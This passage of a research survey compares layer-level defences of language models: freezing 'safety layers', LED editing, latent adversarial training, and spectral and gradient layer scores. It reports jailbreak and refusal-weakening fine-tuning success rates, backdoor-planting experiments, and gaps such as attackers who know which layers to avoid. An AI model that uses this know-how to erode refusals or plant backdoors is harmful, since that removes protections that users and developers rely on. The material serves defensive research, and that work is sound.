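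The defence freezes this band and fine-tunes all the other layers. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model answered after fine-tuning on data that contained no harmful requests but was designed to weaken refusals.

| Model and band | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Layers before the band frozen | Band frozen | Layers after the band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–12 | 5.77% | 42.69% | 65.77% | 6.15% | 33.65% |
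| Llama-2-7b-chat, 6–14 | 1.35% | 58.85% | 70.96% | 6.73% | 50.58% |
| gemma-2b-it, 6–11 | 3.27% | 54.04% | 57.88% | 6.35% | 44.42% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, 11–15 | 0.77% | 87.69% | 65.58% | 3.27% | 58.65% |

This is stronger evidence for choosing particular layers than most of the classifier studies offer. The comparison is fairest in Gemma, because its 18 layers divide into three groups of six. Freezing the middle six preserved nearly all the refusals. When either of the other groups was frozen, the model refused only about half of the harmful requests, much the same as with no layers frozen. In Llama-3, freezing 7 layers in the band worked far better than freezing the 19 layers after it.

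The protection was much weaker when the data included openly harmful examples. With 50 of these added to 1,000 ordinary examples, Llama-2-chat answered 7.9% of harmful requests if the band was frozen and 26.0% if nothing was frozen. With 200, the rates were 68.3% and 93.5%. For Phi-3 they were 78.8% and 98.8%.

Li and colleagues assume that a company offering fine-tuning would filter out such examples, and that the attacker doesn't know where the safety layers are. The adaptive standard for classifier defences is stricter than the second assumption, because it requires testing against attackers who know how the defence works. An attacker who knew which layers were the safety layers could look for data that weakens refusals through the other layers. The defence also doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and fine-tunes the model without freezing any layers.

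Freezing the band didn't seem to stop the models from learning the intended task. Llama-3 scored 0.311 for overlap with reference answers when the band was frozen and 0.299 when it wasn't. But the results don't include the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell how much either version learned.

### Editing layers against jailbreaks

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) also wrote about "safety layers" in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, but they studied jailbreaks and found the layers differently. They removed runs of consecutive layers, up to half the model, and checked whether the shortened model answered harmful requests that the full model refused. They defined the safety layers as those that appeared most often in the runs whose removal led the model to answer, and most of these were early layers.

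Their method, LED, then works in three steps:

1. Choose the layers to edit, which are the safety layers plus a few from the middle of the model.
2. Find the layers that favour a harmful answer. To do this, apply the model's output layer directly to each layer's features, which gives a probability for every token.
3. Train the edited layers so that the layers found in step 2 favour a refusal instead.

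For step 2, the score of layer $i$ is

$$T_i = \frac{p_i(t)}{\max_k p_i(k)}$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the probability that layer $i$ gives to the token $t$ from the model's harmful answer. A layer becomes a target if its average score is above 0.5. In both models tested, Zhao and colleagues used layers 29 to 31 as targets. They edited layers 2–6 and 13–15 in Mistral-7B, and layers 4–6 and 13–15 in Llama2-7B.

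Li and colleagues write that LED's safety layers differ entirely from their own, naming Llama-2 as an example. But if both groups number the layers in the same way, layer 6 is in both sets, and two of the extra middle layers that LED edits, 13 and 14, are also in Li and colleagues' band.

The next table shows the average success rates of five jailbreak attacks. LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weights, used the same data as LED. SafeDecoding adjusts the token probabilities as the model generates text and doesn't select any layers.

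| Model | No defence | LoRA | SafeDecoding | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 47.6% | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 20.8% | 9.1% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

LED did best, but SafeDecoding achieved most of LED's reduction without choosing layers. LED also preserved more of the model's usefulness. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.26 to 7.08 with LED and to 6.89 with SafeDecoding.

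Zhao and colleagues also edited different layers of Mistral-7B. Here the success rates are averages over four of the attacks.

| Layers edited | Average attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Editing layer 4, a safety layer, worked only slightly better than editing layer 13, which isn't one. Editing layer 26 worked badly, but that layer is also only three layers before the first target, so an edit there has few layers in which to take effect. The results fit a preference for safety layers, but they fit equally well a simpler rule of editing layers some distance before the targets.

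The training objective mattered as well. Applying LoRA to the safety layers alone barely improved robustness, except against one attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because LoRA trained only the final output, while LED trains several late layers to favour a refusal. If so, the choice of safety layers doesn't fully explain LED's results.

They also observed that the features of jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests stayed similar through the middle layers and separated only in the late ones, much as the class changed only in the last few layers in the probe experiments on ResNet-152. Some layers still gave refusal tokens a fairly high probability even when the model went on to answer. However, these attacks targeted the model's output, and, as in the image experiments, an attack aimed at the middle layers might change those as well. The tests of LED used the attacks' default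 settings, which don't target the edited layers.

### Attacking hidden features during training

Latent adversarial training is meant to fix problems that developers haven't found, both in the image experiments by Casper and colleagues and in language models, where these problems include unfamiliar jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues state that they aren't defending against an attacker who can reach the hidden features. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same rationale for attacking hidden features.

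As with images, they chose which layer to attack by trial, without first measuring sensitivity. In a 24-layer text classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, they attacked layer 3. They compared this training with training against attacks on the embeddings, using a summary of the trade-off between clean performance and robustness. The improvement from attacking layer 3 was 1.1% greater for attacks written by people and 1.0% greater for planted trojans. In their image experiment, the corresponding advantage against unfamiliar attacks was 68%. Some versions of the training made a language model more responsive to its trojan.

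Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the hidden attack a specific goal. Where Casper and colleagues' attack moves the model away from a good answer, theirs moves it towards a particular bad one, $\tilde y$. For a single layer $i$, the attack looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon} L\big(g_i(h_i(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

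The trainer then updates the model so that it refuses despite the perturbation. The attack changes only the prompt's features, not the answer's.

Sheshadri and colleagues also chose layers by trial. Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and they settled on four layers spread evenly through the model (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama2-7B-chat). Unlike selection by sensitivity, even spacing takes no account of differences between layers.

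Six kinds of attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct 19.6% of the time on average. Training on examples of refusals reduced this to 6.0%, and adding attacks on the embeddings and hidden features to the training reduced it to 1.8%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Because the embedding and hidden-feature attacks were added together, this comparison can't separate their effects. Llama-2 was also trained with embedding attacks alone, and adding hidden-feature attacks gave the best average robustness.

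Training Llama-2 with the hidden attacks also took far less computation than an older defence, which trains on adversarial prompts. It needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the model and matched or beat the older defence on all but one measure.

Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the trained Llama-3 model. However, they estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automatic grader counted as successful attacks may have been false positives, so the true success rates could be lower than reported.

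### Where fine-tuning has most effect

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* selects layers before fine-tuning, without using any harmful text. Its score for layer $i$ is the layer's average similarity to its neighbours, up to $k$ layers away on each side:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j\neq 0}}^{k} \mathrm{CKA}(X_i, X_{i+j})$$

$X_i$ contains layer $i$'s features for a batch of texts. CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the same texts, and equals 1 if the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall size. A low $\delta_i$ therefore means that the model reorganises its features sharply at that point. The study calls the layers with the lowest $\delta_i$ critical.

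To test whether the score $\delta_i$ predicts where fine-tuning matters, the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, then restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The loss rose most when the restored layers had the lowest $\delta_i$. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between the score and the loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets.

They then fine-tuned models on data that planted a backdoor, freezing either the five lowest-scoring layers or the five highest-scoring ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests to which the model gave the most harmful kind of answer, as judged by GPT-4.

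| Model | Nothing frozen | Five non-critical layers frozen | Five critical layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the critical layers worked best in every model, but freezing the non-critical ones still gave about half of the full reduction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and roughly two-thirds or more in the other two models. Freezing the critical layers instead increased the reduction by 9 to 10 points. The results cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether models with frozen layers could still learn a legitimate task from the same kind of training.

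This study offers some support for Li and colleagues' defence. It found a marked reorganisation between the 8th and 14th layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, close to their band of layers 6 to 14. Two quite different measurements thus gave overlapping parts of the model, and freezing the chosen layers helped in both cases.

The reorganisation appeared with arithmetic problems and general questions, not just harmful requests, so their defence may protect refusals partly because fine-tuning of any kind acts strongly through the middle layers. Li and colleagues' comparison with models before safety training still suggests that some of what happens in these layers is specific to harmful requests, and both explanations could be true.

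### Two measurements without a tested defence

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, come closer to the classifier studies, because they compare clean texts with adversarially altered versions. They multiply a layer's features by the gradient of the loss with respect to them, take the length of the result, and record how much it changes under attack:

$$a_i = \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right\|_2, \qquad \Delta_i = \left|a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{adv}}\right|$$

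If a feature becomes ten times larger and the next layer compensates, its gradient becomes ten times smaller, so the product $a_i$ stays the same. Displacement scores change under this rescaling.

The embedding layer was the most sensitive component in every Llama-2 model tested. A matrix near the end of each layer's feed-forward part was always among the four most sensitive components. The embedding layer's result is hard to interpret because the altered words enter there, so some change is unavoidable. $\Delta_i$ is also an absolute difference, so a component with large values of $a_i$ can rank highly even if its relative change is small.

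Asante and colleagues hoped to guide methods that compress models without making them less robust. Their compression experiments used existing methods that don't take this ranking into account, so the ranking hasn't yet led to a tested defence.

*LayerTracer* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "vulnerable layer" differently, as the layer where disturbing the attention module's output changes the model's next-token probabilities the most. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the early and late layers were more sensitive than the middle ones. The differences were smaller in the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models.

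No adversary chooses this disturbance, and a large shift may only show that the layer is important. Wu and colleagues recommend freezing the early and late layers of small models when training new architectures, but they didn't test this advice or any defence against attacks. The advice would leave the middle layers trainable, while Li and colleagues freeze them, though the two groups have different aims.

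### Shared methods and shared names

Some classifier measurements have close counterparts in language models, but researchers often use them for another purpose.

| Classifier measurement | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | None in these defences | |
| Downstream fragility | Hidden attacks by Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues | They use the attacks for training, not to rank layers |
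| Robustness after retraining part of the network | Freezing tests by Li and colleagues | The attacker influences the training data |
| Depth at which the correct class disappears | Zhao and colleagues' token probabilities at each layer | The scores choose training targets |
| Weight criticality | Li and colleagues' scaling of weights | They count refusals of harmless questions, and don't search for the worst change |

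Latent adversarial training carried over to language models almost unchanged. It still applies PGD to hidden features and limits the size of the perturbation. The terms "critical" and "vulnerable" also carried over, but mostly with different meanings. In the spectral study, a critical layer is one where ordinary text causes a sharp change in the features, and in *LayerTracer* a vulnerable layer is one that changes the output when disturbed. Neither definition involves an adversarial input.

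The freezing tests resemble an earlier experiment on image classifiers but gave a different result. When Bakiskan and colleagues froze the first half of a robust network and retrained the rest on clean images, the network lost most of its robustness. Li and colleagues froze a third of Gemma's layers and kept nearly all of its refusals. One likely reason is that Bakiskan and colleagues replaced the other layers' weights with random values before retraining, while fine-tuning starts from weights that already support refusal. Li and colleagues also tested their models with plain harmful requests, whereas Bakiskan and colleagues attacked theirs with 100 steps of PGD. A fair comparison would also require testing the fine-tuned language models with jailbreaks.
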